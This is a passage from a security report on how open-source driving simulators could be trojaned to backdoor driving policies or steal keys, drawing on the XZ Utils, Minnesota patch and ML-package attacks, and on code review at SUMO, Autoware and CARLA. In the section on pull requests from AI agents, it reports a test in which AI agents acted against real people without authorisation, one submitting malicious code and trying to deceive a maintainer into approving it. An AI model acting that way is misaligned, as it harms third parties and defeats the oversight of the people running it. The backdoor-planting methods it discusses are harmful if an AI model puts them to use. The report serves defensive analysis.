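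An attacker can add a sudden left turn that no driver made to a recording and give it a high reward. In live practice on a simulator, the policy chooses its own actions and the user's code may calculate the reward, so a trojaned simulator would have to influence the policy indirectly, as Daze does by changing what follows an action. Nobody has yet shown that Daze can teach a policy to recognise a movement by several cars. With MetaDrive's default reward, however, a contributor could have much of the access that Yu and Liu assumed.

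A trojaned simulator more closely matches the attack described by Chen and colleagues if a developer uses it to record training data. Suppose the simulator's own automatic driver steers the car and the simulator saves each state, action and reward. Malicious code in the simulator could then alter all three, as the dishonest labelling company could. A developer who downloads a clean dataset recorded before the simulator was compromised would be safe from this attack.

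The controller attack is harder to reproduce. Burbano and colleagues calculated their changes from a complete set of recordings, using a model of the vehicle and the victim's exact tuning method. A contributor submits code before those recordings exist and usually doesn't know how each user will tune a controller. Engineers would also normally retune the controller on the real car, because its brakes and tyres don't behave exactly like the simulated ones. A false measurement in a simulator could produce a badly tuned controller, but it is much less likely to produce one that drives well and fails only at a rhythm the attacker has chosen.

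For image models, the comparison attack in Oygenblik and colleagues' paper is a better guide to simulators than VillainNet. VillainNet changes the training calculation, which a simulator cannot do. In the comparison attack, the researchers trained a SuperNet in the ordinary way on traffic-sign images, some of which carried a trigger and a false label. A simulator that supplies labelled images could plausibly supply such images too. The backdoor worked 99.7% of the time on average and affected all 1,000 sampled subnetworks, so a defender with a reliable test would need to check only one of them.

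A simulator used for labelling would be less useful for attacking the vision-language models that Ni and colleagues studied. Those models learned from written driving advice, whereas a simulator's labels usually record what is in the image and where. An attacker would probably also have to control that advice or the model.

Key theft applies most directly to trojaned simulators because it does not depend on what any model learns. A simulator usually runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so malicious code inside it could read any vehicle keys that person can read. Teams that use one workstation for both simulation and vehicle setup are the most exposed, and creating the keys on a separate machine would remove this route. To move the vehicle, the attacker would still need a way to send messages on its network, which a simulator on an office computer does not usually provide.

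## Cases of malicious code in open-source projects

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers gave the attacker access to the data, the model or the simulator. A real attacker would first have to get malicious code into a project that people use. Attackers have done this in other open-source software, though no known case involved a driving simulator.

### A contributor who became a maintainer

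XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, depend on it. In February 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released a version that contained a backdoor, in the sense of a secret way into a computer rather than a hidden response in a trained model. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

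Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the right to publish that release. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021, and the next ones also seem to have been harmless. Lasse Collin was maintaining XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. In the spring of 2022, several people complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to hand over to someone else. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so those identities were probably invented for the purpose. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. By the end of June, he was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

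Jia Tan could merge changes by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) explains that Jia Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. By then the name had a convincing record of contributions. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects.

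Most of the malicious code in XZ Utils was in binary files that looked like test data. The project had contained such files for years, and its documentation warned that many had no readable source. The instructions that turned the malicious files into part of the program appeared only in the packaged release, so a careful reader of the public source code could have found only some unexplained test files.

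The first malicious release came out on 24 February 2024, and Debian added it to its development version two days later. Jia Tan published a second one on 9 March. The public warning came on 29 March, 34 days after the first release and about 29 months after Jia Tan's first patch.

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Andres Freund, a software engineer who noted that he was not a security researcher, described how he found the backdoor. Remote logins on his test machine had become slow, with a failed attempt taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but the backdoor was in the upstream release. At the time, the compromised versions had mostly reached pre-release editions of Linux, so few ordinary servers were running them.

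### Which controls failed in XZ Utils

The most important failure was that one person could write, approve and publish a change. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends that several people review each change, which would have made the attack harder. But a project with one tired volunteer may have no other reviewers, and Jia Tan became a maintainer because of that shortage.

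Signatures did not protect users either. Collin, who writes as Larhzu on GitHub, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both malicious releases. The signatures were genuine, and users had no reason to distrust Jia Tan. Google's automated bug-finding service was also testing XZ Utils, but from March 2023 it sent its reports to Jia Tan.

A second reviewer would not necessarily have caught the malicious code. On 28 February 2024, a small typing error in another change switched off a security feature. The record lists Collin as the committer. He may have missed the error, although Jia Tan could have forged the entry.

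A routine clean-up in another project nearly stopped the attack by chance. The backdoor reached the login program through an intermediate library, whose developers were already removing its connection to XZ Utils. They merged the change on 5 March, but it did not protect systems that had not yet adopted it. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) divides the attack into stages and discusses defences for each. The clean-up supports this approach because it shows that defenders can interrupt an attack at a point far from the malicious code.

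Copies of a malicious release can remain available after the release is withdrawn. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that in August 2025 the security company Binarly found the XZ backdoor in a dozen Debian container images that were still available for download. Debian kept them as historical records. People could likewise keep downloading copies of a trojaned simulator after the trojan is discovered.

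### How closely XZ Utils resembles a simulator

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) argues that the XZ Utils attackers exploited the whole process of developing open-source software, from relations between volunteers to automated build settings. Simulator projects rely on much the same process, and their maps and precompiled releases are also hard to inspect.

An attacker would gain less from a trojaned simulator, however. XZ Utils offered a possible way into servers all over the world, which might justify more than two years of work. A simulator could influence an unknown number of driving policies, but few of them will ever control a car. An attacker that patient would probably choose a different target unless they were after a particular vehicle developer.

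Malicious code might also be harder to detect in a simulator. Freund could measure a symptom and compare the affected version with a normal one, but a simulator could occasionally return a misleading state without running slowly or crashing.

Other attackers have exploited a tired maintainer's willingness to accept help. In 2018, the owner of event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, handed it to a volunteer who then added code to steal bitcoin. Xygeni notes that soon after the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered, two open-source foundations warned of similar takeover attempts against JavaScript projects.

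A future attacker might need to do less real work to appear reliable. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 important projects on GitHub and found that outsiders could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of them, for example to make an account look more trustworthy. A false record would help most when a maintainer only glances at a stranger's profile. Collin, however, had worked with Jia Tan for months and could judge Jia Tan's code, which was good.

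The XZ Utils case is strong evidence that an attacker can become a maintainer. Jia Tan did not need a reviewer's approval when the attack began, so the case is weak evidence about whether a stranger could get malicious code past a reviewer.

### The University of Minnesota's deceptive patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tried to test reviewers directly. They chose the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which accepts patches by email from anyone. Using false names, they sent small patches that appeared to fix minor faults but were also meant to introduce a memory error, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Wu and Lu called these patches "hypocrite commits" and planned to warn the maintainers before anyone merged one.

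In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu presented three of the five patches sent under false names as proof that the method was practical. They wrote that in all three cases maintainers had agreed not to go ahead with the incorrect patch. Two later accounts contradict this: the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) and the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). Together they establish what happened to all five patches.

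| Patch | Did it contain a planted bug? | What the kernel's reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, because the researchers misunderstood the code and wrote a valid patch | Accepted it |
| 2 | Yes | Rejected it as a near copy of a patch withdrawn in 2019 |
| 3 | Yes | Found two other faults but missed the planted bug |
| 4 | Yes | Found another fault but missed the planted bug |
| 5 | No, it was a real fix sent from a false account by mistake | Ignored it, having recognised the name as false |

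No bad patch got in, so the board concluded that review had worked as intended. But reviewers identified the planted bug in only one of the three cases. They had an advantage in that case because someone had made nearly the same mistake in 2019, apparently in good faith, and the maintainers had accepted it. In the other two cases, the reviewers suggested improvements to the patch, which a real attacker could have made before trying again.

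Three patches are far too few to estimate how often an attacker would succeed. Wu and Lu therefore also studied accidental memory bugs of the same kind from January 2015 to August 2020, and calculated a "catch rate":

catch rate = N_C / (N_C + N_E)

where N_C is the number of bugs that reviewers caught and N_E is the number that reached the kernel and were discovered later. It was 56.6% for their baseline group and 19.4% for the type of bug that reviewers found hardest. Wu and Lu treat these figures as upper limits, since undiscovered bugs are missing from N_E. But N_C is probably incomplete as well, because a contributor who spots a mistake after a private comment may leave no public record of it. The real rate could be higher or lower.

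In one of the study's examples, a plausible one-line fix accidentally introduced a vulnerability that stayed in the kernel for five years.

These results are only a rough guide to simulators. A memory error is wrong in any program, and kernel developers have automated tools that search for such errors. Reviewers of a simulator may have to decide whether a tyre should grip slightly less on a wet road, and a harmful change could look reasonable. On the other hand, Wu and Lu wanted only to introduce a general weakness. Code meant to plant a backdoor in a driving policy would have to do something much more specific, so reviewers would have more to notice.

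### The ethical dispute

Wu and Lu had not asked the maintainers for consent or consulted their university's ethics board before the experiment. After Lu described the work on Twitter in November 2020, four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, complained in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper. They argued that the study had experimented on people and might make open-source developers distrust academics. They also worried that automated systems could have copied a bad patch into older versions of Linux without copying the later correction.

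In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) replied that they had studied a process and had collected no personal information. The ethics board had by then decided that the work was not research on human subjects. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting the maintainers' time, but said they had kept each patch under five lines so that it would take less effort to read.

There is a reasonable case for some deception, because reviewers who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual, and the result may not apply to ordinary reviews. In the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), published by the Linux news site LWN, one reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. Another replied that a senior manager approves those tests and that employees have usually accepted them as a condition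 of their jobs.

As that reply suggests, Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior kernel developers for permission. Those developers could then have stopped a bad patch while the reviewers worked normally. The conference's program committee instead proposed a controlled experiment on a simulated project. This would have been safer, but volunteers who know they are in an experiment may not behave like busy maintainers.

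The program committee concluded in its *IEEE S&P’21 Program Committee Statement Regarding The “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) that the work had broken established guidelines for computing research. The researchers had deceived people without telling them afterwards, and had given the ethics board too little detail. The committee also found that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. It admitted that it had wrongly failed to follow up when one member mentioned a possible ethical problem during the original review.

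Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021 and accepted that they should have obtained consent. The conference set up a standing ethics committee for the following year. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) partly credits the affair for the attention now paid to research ethics in computer security.

The Minnesota dispute also limits the evidence researchers can collect about simulators. The most direct test would be to send disguised malicious changes to a project such as CARLA and count how many its reviewers accept, but no responsible researcher could now do that without the project's permission.

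### The audit of 435 commits

The argument became much more heated in April 2021, when another researcher in the same group submitted a poor-quality patch to the kernel. Senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, quoted by LWN, accused the group of testing the reviewers again. The researcher denied it, but Kroah-Hartman asked maintainers to reject all patches from the university, and kernel developers began to recheck those they had already accepted. The program committee later described the work behind the patch as an unrelated project.

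They examined 435 accepted changes, or commits, and sorted them as follows:

| Result of the audit | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| In need of removal or repair | 39 |
| Faulty, but already repaired | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Faulty and withdrawn at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 include the valid patch sent under a false name, which the kernel's rules do not allow. Excluding that patch, 64 of the 435 commits (about 15%) contained a mistake. The university said it had deliberately sent bad patches only in the "hypocrite commits" study, and the audit gave no reason to doubt this.

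These honest mistakes are better evidence of how well review works than the three planted bugs. Reviewers had accepted more than 60 faulty changes from one group of competent, well-meaning contributors. Other developers found 25 of the faults during their normal work, but the other 38 were found only in a special search prompted by suspicion. Many of the faults may have been harmless, since a faulty commit does not necessarily create a vulnerability.

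A reader of LWN counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for helping with the search. Most open-source projects have far fewer qualified reviewers, so a simulator's maintainers who discovered a hostile contributor might have to remove all of that person's work without checking it.

Even this audit missed a visiting student who had sent four patches from a private email address, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The university volunteered that information, which a hostile contributor would not do. Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches* reports that Kroah-Hartman submitted the resulting corrections for the next version of the kernel.

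### Attacks on machine-learning packages

Attackers have compromised several packages that are widely used in machine learning, including by developers of driving models. In most of these cases, the attackers did not have to deceive a reviewer.

In December 2022, an attacker exploited the nightly builds of PyTorch. These builds needed a package that PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and the installation program downloaded the public copy instead. Linux users who installed a nightly build this way from 25 to 30 December also received a program that collected files and login keys. The attack did not alter PyTorch's own code or affect its stable releases. The maintainers renamed the package and reserved the new name on PyPI. The person responsible claimed to have been doing security research, as Wu and Lu had,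 but this program had taken private files from people's computers.

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics is more relevant to autonomous vehicles, because the company publishes popular software for detecting objects in images. An outsider ran code in the project's automated build system by opening pull requests, which no maintainer merged. The attacker then used the system to publish two releases that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Both carried valid provenance because the project's real build system had made them. The first stayed online for about 12 hours. Users noticed that the published package did not match the source code on GitHub, the same kind of mismatch that had gone unnoticed in XZ Utils for a month. Two days later, the attacker published two more releases with a stolen publishing key that the project had not revoked.

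Some attackers only imitate a well-known name. In January 2025, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was in the news, somebody uploaded two PyPI packages whose names resembled the company's. The packages stole passwords and keys. PyPI removed them the same day, after about 200 downloads.

In a more serious theft in March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. They had stolen the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. The malicious versions also collected passwords and keys. A developer discovered the attack within hours because a mistake in the malicious code crashed his computer. The attack shows that a project has to trust every tool its build system runs, including security scanners.

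The Ultralytics attack is the most worrying precedent for a simulator because it shows that a pull request can do damage before anyone approves it, if the project's automated checks give an outsider's code too much access. However, all four attacks were discovered within days, which may be enough time for theft but not for altering a driving policy.

### Pull requests from AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has reported a case in which the attackers were AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, AISI was testing agents on a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* (2026) states that it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these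 actions.

In the most serious incident, an agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive people into approving it, but the maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer. AISI says a member of the public examined the suspicious code in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

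For the test, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions affected real people. The agent was trying to complete the exercise and had no interest in the project's users.

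Human review worked here, but AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The maintainer also had help from an alert stranger, which a small project cannot count on. The agent's attempt lasted at most a few days, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent could behave well for two years, as Jia Tan did. A person who wants to deceive 50 projects has to write to 50 maintainers, but agents could do this in parallel, so such attempts now take less effort.

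*Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier campaign, in February 2026, in which a GitHub account attacked the automated build systems of six major projects, using 14 pull requests over about 37 hours of activity. Its code ran in three of them, including Trivy. Cohen calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", so a person may have directed some of the work. As with Ultralytics, the code could have run before a maintainer read and rejected the pull request.

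### Placing the cases

Ladisa and colleagues sort 107 attack methods into three broad groups. An attacker can publish a new malicious package, imitate the name of a real one, or corrupt a legitimate package. The fake car-diagnostic tools that Ahmed described belong to the first group and the DeepSeek imitations to the second. The third group is the most relevant to established simulators. Ladisa and colleagues divide it by whether the malicious code enters with a contribution, during the build or during distribution.

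| Case | Where the code entered | How long users could install it | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux patches, 2020 | Contribution | No buggy patch was released | Research |
| PyTorch-nightly, 2022 | Distribution | 5 days | Files and login keys |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Contribution and distribution | 34 days before the public warning | Access to servers |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Build, then distribution | About 12 hours for the first release | Cryptocurrency |
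| LiteLLM, 2026 | Distribution | Hours | Passwords and keys |
| AI agent's pull request, 2026 | Contribution | Never merged | Completing a test |

A dishonest owner, a hostile contributor and an attacker who took over something trusted have all distributed malicious code through open-source software, so it is realistic that someone could get such code into a simulator. But both attempts by strangers to get malicious code approved in a pull request failed, and the attackers who succeeded mostly avoided review altogether. A defender with limited time should probably secure publishing rights and build systems before asking reviewers to read every line more suspiciously.

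### What the known cases leave out

The table includes only attacks that somebody discovered. Most of the attackers wanted passwords, money or access to computers, and none tried to change what a model learns. Attacks with these aims tend to leave evidence. For example, stolen files have to travel over a network, and mining cryptocurrency keeps a processor busy.

This pattern could mean that such attacks are rare, or that people seldom find them. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers carried out 100 thefts and 10 attempts to alter a model's training, and that investigators discovered 90% of the thefts but only 5% of the attempts. The public record would then contain about 90 thefts and probably no attempts to alter a model's training, much as it would if nobody had ever made one.

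Luck also played a large part in the discoveries. Freund happened to investigate a half-second delay, and the LiteLLM attackers made a mistake that crashed a computer. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) argues that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects. Attackers who made no visible mistake would be missing from the record.

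Failed attempts often go unrecorded too. A maintainer who quickly closes a suspicious pull request seldom reports it and may never learn whether the contributor was malicious or careless. The AI agent's attempt became public because the institute that ran the agent investigated and disclosed it. Without knowing how many attempts failed or how many successes remain undiscovered, nobody can calculate how likely an attacker is to get malicious code into a project, so the 94 incidents linked to Ladisa and colleagues' catalogue cannot be used to estimate that probability for simulators.

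## How simulator projects review and release code

A simulator project's rules and pull requests show how many people an attacker would have to get past to add malicious code. SUMO, Autoware and CARLA differ most in whether anyone besides the author has to approve a change.

| Project | Who can merge | Does someone else have to approve? | Date or version of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Elected committers | Not for a committer's own changes | January and November 2026 |
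| Autoware | Anyone with write access | Yes, a code owner or maintainer | Version 1.8.0 |
| CARLA | The project team | Code owners receive a request, but older guides contain no approval rule | Guide for version 0.9.7; pull requests from May 2025 to May 2026 |

### SUMO

Eclipse SUMO's *Git and Issue Workflow*, as it stood on 2 January 2026, describes a "Code First" approach that favours speed, with developers working directly in the main branch. The project strongly encourages them to run the tests before adding a change but does not enforce this through automated checks or compulsory pull requests, and changes occasionally break the build.

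Outsiders have to take a slower route. They open an account with the Eclipse Foundation, sign its contributor agreement online, add a sign-off line to each change and send a pull request. The email address on the change must match the account. These steps settle who owns the code and under what licence the project may use it, but they would not expose a false identity, because anyone with an email address can complete them.

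Existing committers elect new ones, usually people they know. Eclipse Foundation's *Committer Election for Mirko Barthauer on Eclipse SUMO has started* bases its case for the nominee on a full-time job at the German Aerospace Center and 28 merged pull requests. A stranger would find such a job hard to match. Eclipse Foundation's *Election for Angelo Banse as Committer on Eclipse SUMO* instead cites the nominee's need for access to move the documentation. Eclipse SUMO keeps its documentation in the same repository as its code, so someone who only needs to edit the manual may also get the right to change the simulator. Both nominees worked at the center, and neither notice gives cause for concern about them, but an attacker could try to steal any account with this right.

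On 19 November 2026, ten developers from the German Aerospace Center and one from CERTH, a Greek research centre, met to discuss a "PR surge" at Eclipse SUMO. The project's minutes, *SUMO Developer Meetings 2026* (2026), do not give the surge's size or cause. One proposal was to ask for at least three commits in each pull request: a failing test, the code that fixes the problem, and the same test passing. The developers also considered giving contributors templates and inviting them to the meetings.

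The developers then asked whether to protect the main branch. On GitHub, this can mean blocking any change that lacks an approval or fails a test. They noted that they would first need a good test strategy, which would have to be faster and more stable. Unreliable tests would hold up everybody's work if changes had to pass them. In June, for instance, some tests were failing because SUMO made a different number of routing calls on Linux.

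The developers also asked how to enforce "build integrity for every commit". In context, the phrase may only mean that every version must compile. The minutes record open questions, not audit results, and mention no malicious change.

The three-commit proposal would make honest bug fixes easier to check. It would help less against a dishonest contributor, because a passing test shows that a change does what its author promised, but not whether it also does something else.

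SUMO tests its software every night. According to Eclipse SUMO's undated page *Nightly Build*, the Linux server compiles the latest code, tests individual parts of the program, uploads the packages, and only then runs the acceptance tests, which check the behaviour of the whole program. A user could therefore download a nightly version before the acceptance tests have finished. SUMO also tests changes as they arrive, but a new change cancels any test still running on the previous one, so some versions never get their own result.

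SUMO's main protection is that a small group of colleagues, who meet about every two weeks, write most of the code. One of them must merge any pull request from a stranger. An attacker who took over a committer's account could add code without anyone's approval, and colleagues could object only after the change was in the main branch.

### Autoware and AWSIM

Autoware requires a second person to approve a change before it is merged into the main branch. Each repository has a file that names the "code owners" responsible for its parts. According to Autoware's *Code owners*, part of the documentation for version 1.8.0, GitHub automatically asks these people to review a change and blocks the merge until one of them or a repository maintainer approves. Anyone else may comment on the pull request, but their comments may not be enough to merge it. If the author is the part's only code owner, the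 maintainers review the change instead.

This arrangement would have made Jia Tan's position in XZ Utils less powerful, since one account could not have written and approved the same change. It would not stop two cooperating accounts, or a code owner who approves changes without reading them closely. Also, if nobody reviews a pull request for a week, the maintainers may step in and possibly merge it, although they may know less about that part of the software than its owner.

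The list of owners also needs protection. In Autoware Universe, Autoware's largest collection of packages, an automated job runs at midnight and copies the names from each package's description file into the list of owners. A person can therefore become an owner by adding their name to a package's description file. The change takes effect only after someone merges two pull requests, one for the description and one for the updated list, so a maintainer has two chances to notice an unfamiliar name.

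Autoware has also written rules for code produced with AI. Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, which is undated, calls reviewers' attention the project's scarcest resource, because AI makes changes cheaper to write but no cheaper to understand. The policy allows AI tools under these conditions, among others:

- The contributor must be able to explain every line without AI help.
- The pull request must disclose any substantial use of AI.
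- Unless a review would take only a few minutes, the contributor must describe how they checked the work.
- A person must read everything an AI agent posts before it goes online.
- Nobody should open more pull requests than they can see through to the end.

People, not software, enforce these rules. They can close a pull request without a detailed review if it breaks the policy, and can block repeat offenders. Maintainers have to follow the same rules. Their violations go to the committee that sets the Autoware Foundation's strategy for safety and security under the foundation's *Charter* (2018, last updated on 16 November 2026).

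The policy should help mostly by reducing the careless work reviewers have to read. A dishonest contributor can lie about using AI, and someone who wrote malicious code on purpose can probably explain every line convincingly. The rule against unattended agents would not have stopped the AI agent in AISI's hacking exercise either, because that agent was already acting without authorisation. But the rule would have given the maintainers a reason to close the agent's pull request without first proving that the code was malicious.

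The AI policy covers every repository in the Autoware Foundation's GitHub organisation, and AWSIM, the simulator itself, has belonged to the foundation since May 2026. The code-owner rules describe the repositories that make up the Autoware driving software, so it is unclear whether GitHub blocks unapproved changes to AWSIM in the same way.

### CARLA

Under CARLA's guide for version 0.9.7, contributors open a pull request, and the code must pass automated checks before the team merges it. The checklist covers whether the code compiles, the tests pass and the documentation is up to date, but it does not require a particular number of approvals. A later guide, which survives in a Korean community's copy of the CARLA documentation, adds an intermediate branch called "dev". New code goes there first and reaches the main branch at the next release, which gives the team and early users some time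 to find problems.

Recent pull requests show more review than the old guides call for. On four opened between May 2025 and May 2026, GitHub automatically requested a review from a team of code owners. A request is weaker than Autoware's rule because GitHub can request a review without requiring it before the merge.

The four pull requests also moved at very different speeds. GitHub contributor glopezdiest (2025) asked for a review of support for left-hand traffic on 30 May 2025, and a different account merged the change the next day. A second person was involved, but the speed doesn't show how closely anyone read the code. Daraan (2025) proposed a small fix in *Ue5/import_command* on 20 October 2025 and said that he could not build the relevant version of CARLA to test it. That pull request was still open seven months later, on 27 May 2026. CARLA's team may have held it back because nobody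 had tested it, or they may have been busy. Four pull requests are too few to establish a typical waiting time or to show how often CARLA's team rejects bad code.

An AI model also reviews some changes. When youtalk (2026) proposed several camera and sensor fixes on 12 March, the repository's settings automatically requested a review from GitHub's Copilot, which posted a summary.

CARLA releases were once published largely by hand. The archived page *How to make a release* tells the person in charge to update the version number, label the right versions of the code and artwork, push both to the servers and edit the release page. It asks for a pull request only "if necessary". Under that procedure, one trusted person could probably have published a release alone, as Jia Tan did. The page predates CARLA 1.0, so the team may work differently now.

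CARLA 1.0 was out by mid-November 2026, when TIER IV (2026) announced that it had contributed to the new version's built-in support for Autoware. CARLA now publishes 79 text files of instructions that an AI coding assistant can follow to install, build and run the simulator. The assistant acts with its user's permissions, so a malicious edit to these instructions could do as much damage as one to the code. Reviewers should check them as carefully as they check code.

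### How often reviewers find security flaws

Requiring approval helps only if the reviewer notices the problem. In the Minnesota experiment, Linux reviewers missed the planted bug in two of three patches. Researchers have also run larger tests with people who had agreed to take part.

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. Developers with more experience did not necessarily do better, so a project cannot assume its most senior reviewer will catch what others miss.

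In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review code that failed to check its input properly, a common and well-documented mistake. The developers found the flaw more easily when the code made the possible attack visible. Many who missed it at first found it after the researchers warned them it was there, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still could not find it.

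*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study with 150 participants, found that asking developers to pay attention to security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well produced no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code. Simulator projects could easily add such a request to the form that reviewers see.

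These results probably overstate how well reviewers would detect malicious code in a simulator. The participants were looking for textbook mistakes in short pieces of code, and nobody was trying to persuade them that the code was fine. However, they had no long-term interest in the software, which biases the results in the other direction. A code owner who has worked on a camera model for years may notice an oddity that a hired reviewer would miss.

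AI reviewers could help a project that has too few people, but the published evidence is mixed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. They agreed with most of the AI's comments. Those who started with an AI review found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. They also concentrated on the places the AI had mentioned and searched less elsewhere, which would benefit an attacker whenever the AI overlooked the malicious lines.

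*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested the same product that CARLA uses. Given code samples with known vulnerabilities, the product frequently missed serious ones and commented mainly on style and spelling. Both studies used older models than those available in December 2026, so newer ones may well do better. In its policy, Autoware sensibly recommends that contributors get a review from an AI agent that did not write the code, but insists that this supplement their own reading.

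### Why a plausible change is hard to judge

Many changes to a simulator are valid code either way, so a reviewer has to know how the real world behaves to judge them.

Tyre grip is a simple example. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a friction value of 0.8 gives a stopping distance of 25.5 metres, and a value of 0.7 gives 29.1 metres. Both values are believable for a dry road. A pull request that replaced one with the other would change a single digit, compile without trouble and come with a reasonable explanation, such as better agreement with a particular tyre. To judge it, a reviewer would need measurements from that tyre on that surface.

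Sensor noise is harder still, because developers often add it on purpose. Varying a simulator's images and physics during training (domain randomisation) helps policies cope with the real world, so a noisier camera can be an improvement. No single setting for traffic behaviour is correct everywhere, because the gap drivers will accept before pulling out differs between cities.

Eclipse SUMO's documentation warns users never to edit finished road-network files by hand, because an edited file may load normally but apply slightly different right-of-way rules. The warning concerns honest mistakes by people who know what they are trying to change. A reviewer who sees only the edited lines has even less information for catching such an error.

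The left-hand traffic change in CARLA raised a similar difficulty. Its author wrote that it should in theory have no drawbacks because it was an addition, but acknowledged that some code for right-hand traffic had changed too. A reviewer would have had to understand how CARLA numbers lanes on both kinds of road to confirm that existing maps still worked. Nothing suggests the change was dishonest, but a reviewer may have to take a lot on trust even when the author is candid.

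Some faults go unnoticed until another part of the program uses the faulty code. In May 2026, Kondo (2026), who contributes to CARLA as youtalk, fixed a bug in code that sends camera images. A function overwrote the size of the image with the length of one row, so the simulator sent only one row of pixels. Nothing had used that code until new fisheye cameras did. The bug was then easy to see because the receiving program could not assemble a picture. If the camera had sent complete pictures with slightly wrong colours, training would have continued.

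The changes that are hardest to judge are probably not the most useful to an attacker. A lower friction value affects every drive, so it might teach a policy to brake too early, but it gives the attacker no trigger. The code that Daze needs would have no obvious place in a tyre model, so a specialist reviewer is more likely to question it than to catch a doubtful friction value. Sending each change to the owner of the affected part, as Autoware does, is therefore well suited to simulators if the owner knows the subject.

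### Maps, 3D models and prebuilt libraries

Reviewers normally read a "diff", which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. For a binary file such as a map or a 3D car model, the diff can show little more than that the file has changed.

Older versions of CARLA kept artwork separate from code. CARLA's *How to upgrade content*, written for version 0.9.8, explains that the maps and models are stored in their own repository, which uses a system designed for large files. The project packs them into an archive and labels it with a date and a short code. To add new artwork to the simulator, a developer pastes that label into a text file and opens a pull request. A code reviewer then sees one new line of text, even though the new artwork might include an entire town. CARLA's *Development* page still described this arrangement for version 0.9.14.

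The label lets a careful reviewer find the exact version of the artwork, and CARLA made the repository public, so outsiders could download the files and open them in the game engine's editor. But inspecting a virtual town is slow, and a reviewer might not notice an object with an unusual texture among thousands of others. A map can also hold information that isn't visible, such as the path simulated cars follow through a junction.

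CARLA's artwork had a separate review process. According to the later guide, contributors had to ask the art team for access on the chat service Discord, work in a branch with their own name and wait for the team to check the result. Having to talk to the team first makes an anonymous contribution less likely. According to the guide, the team checked that everything was ready to merge, which sounds more like quality control than a search for tampering.

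With version 1.0, people can also package maps, props and vehicles separately as "content packs", which helps companies that want to keep their test tracks private. But users can then install packs that CARLA's team has never examined, and they would have to decide for themselves whether to trust the maker.

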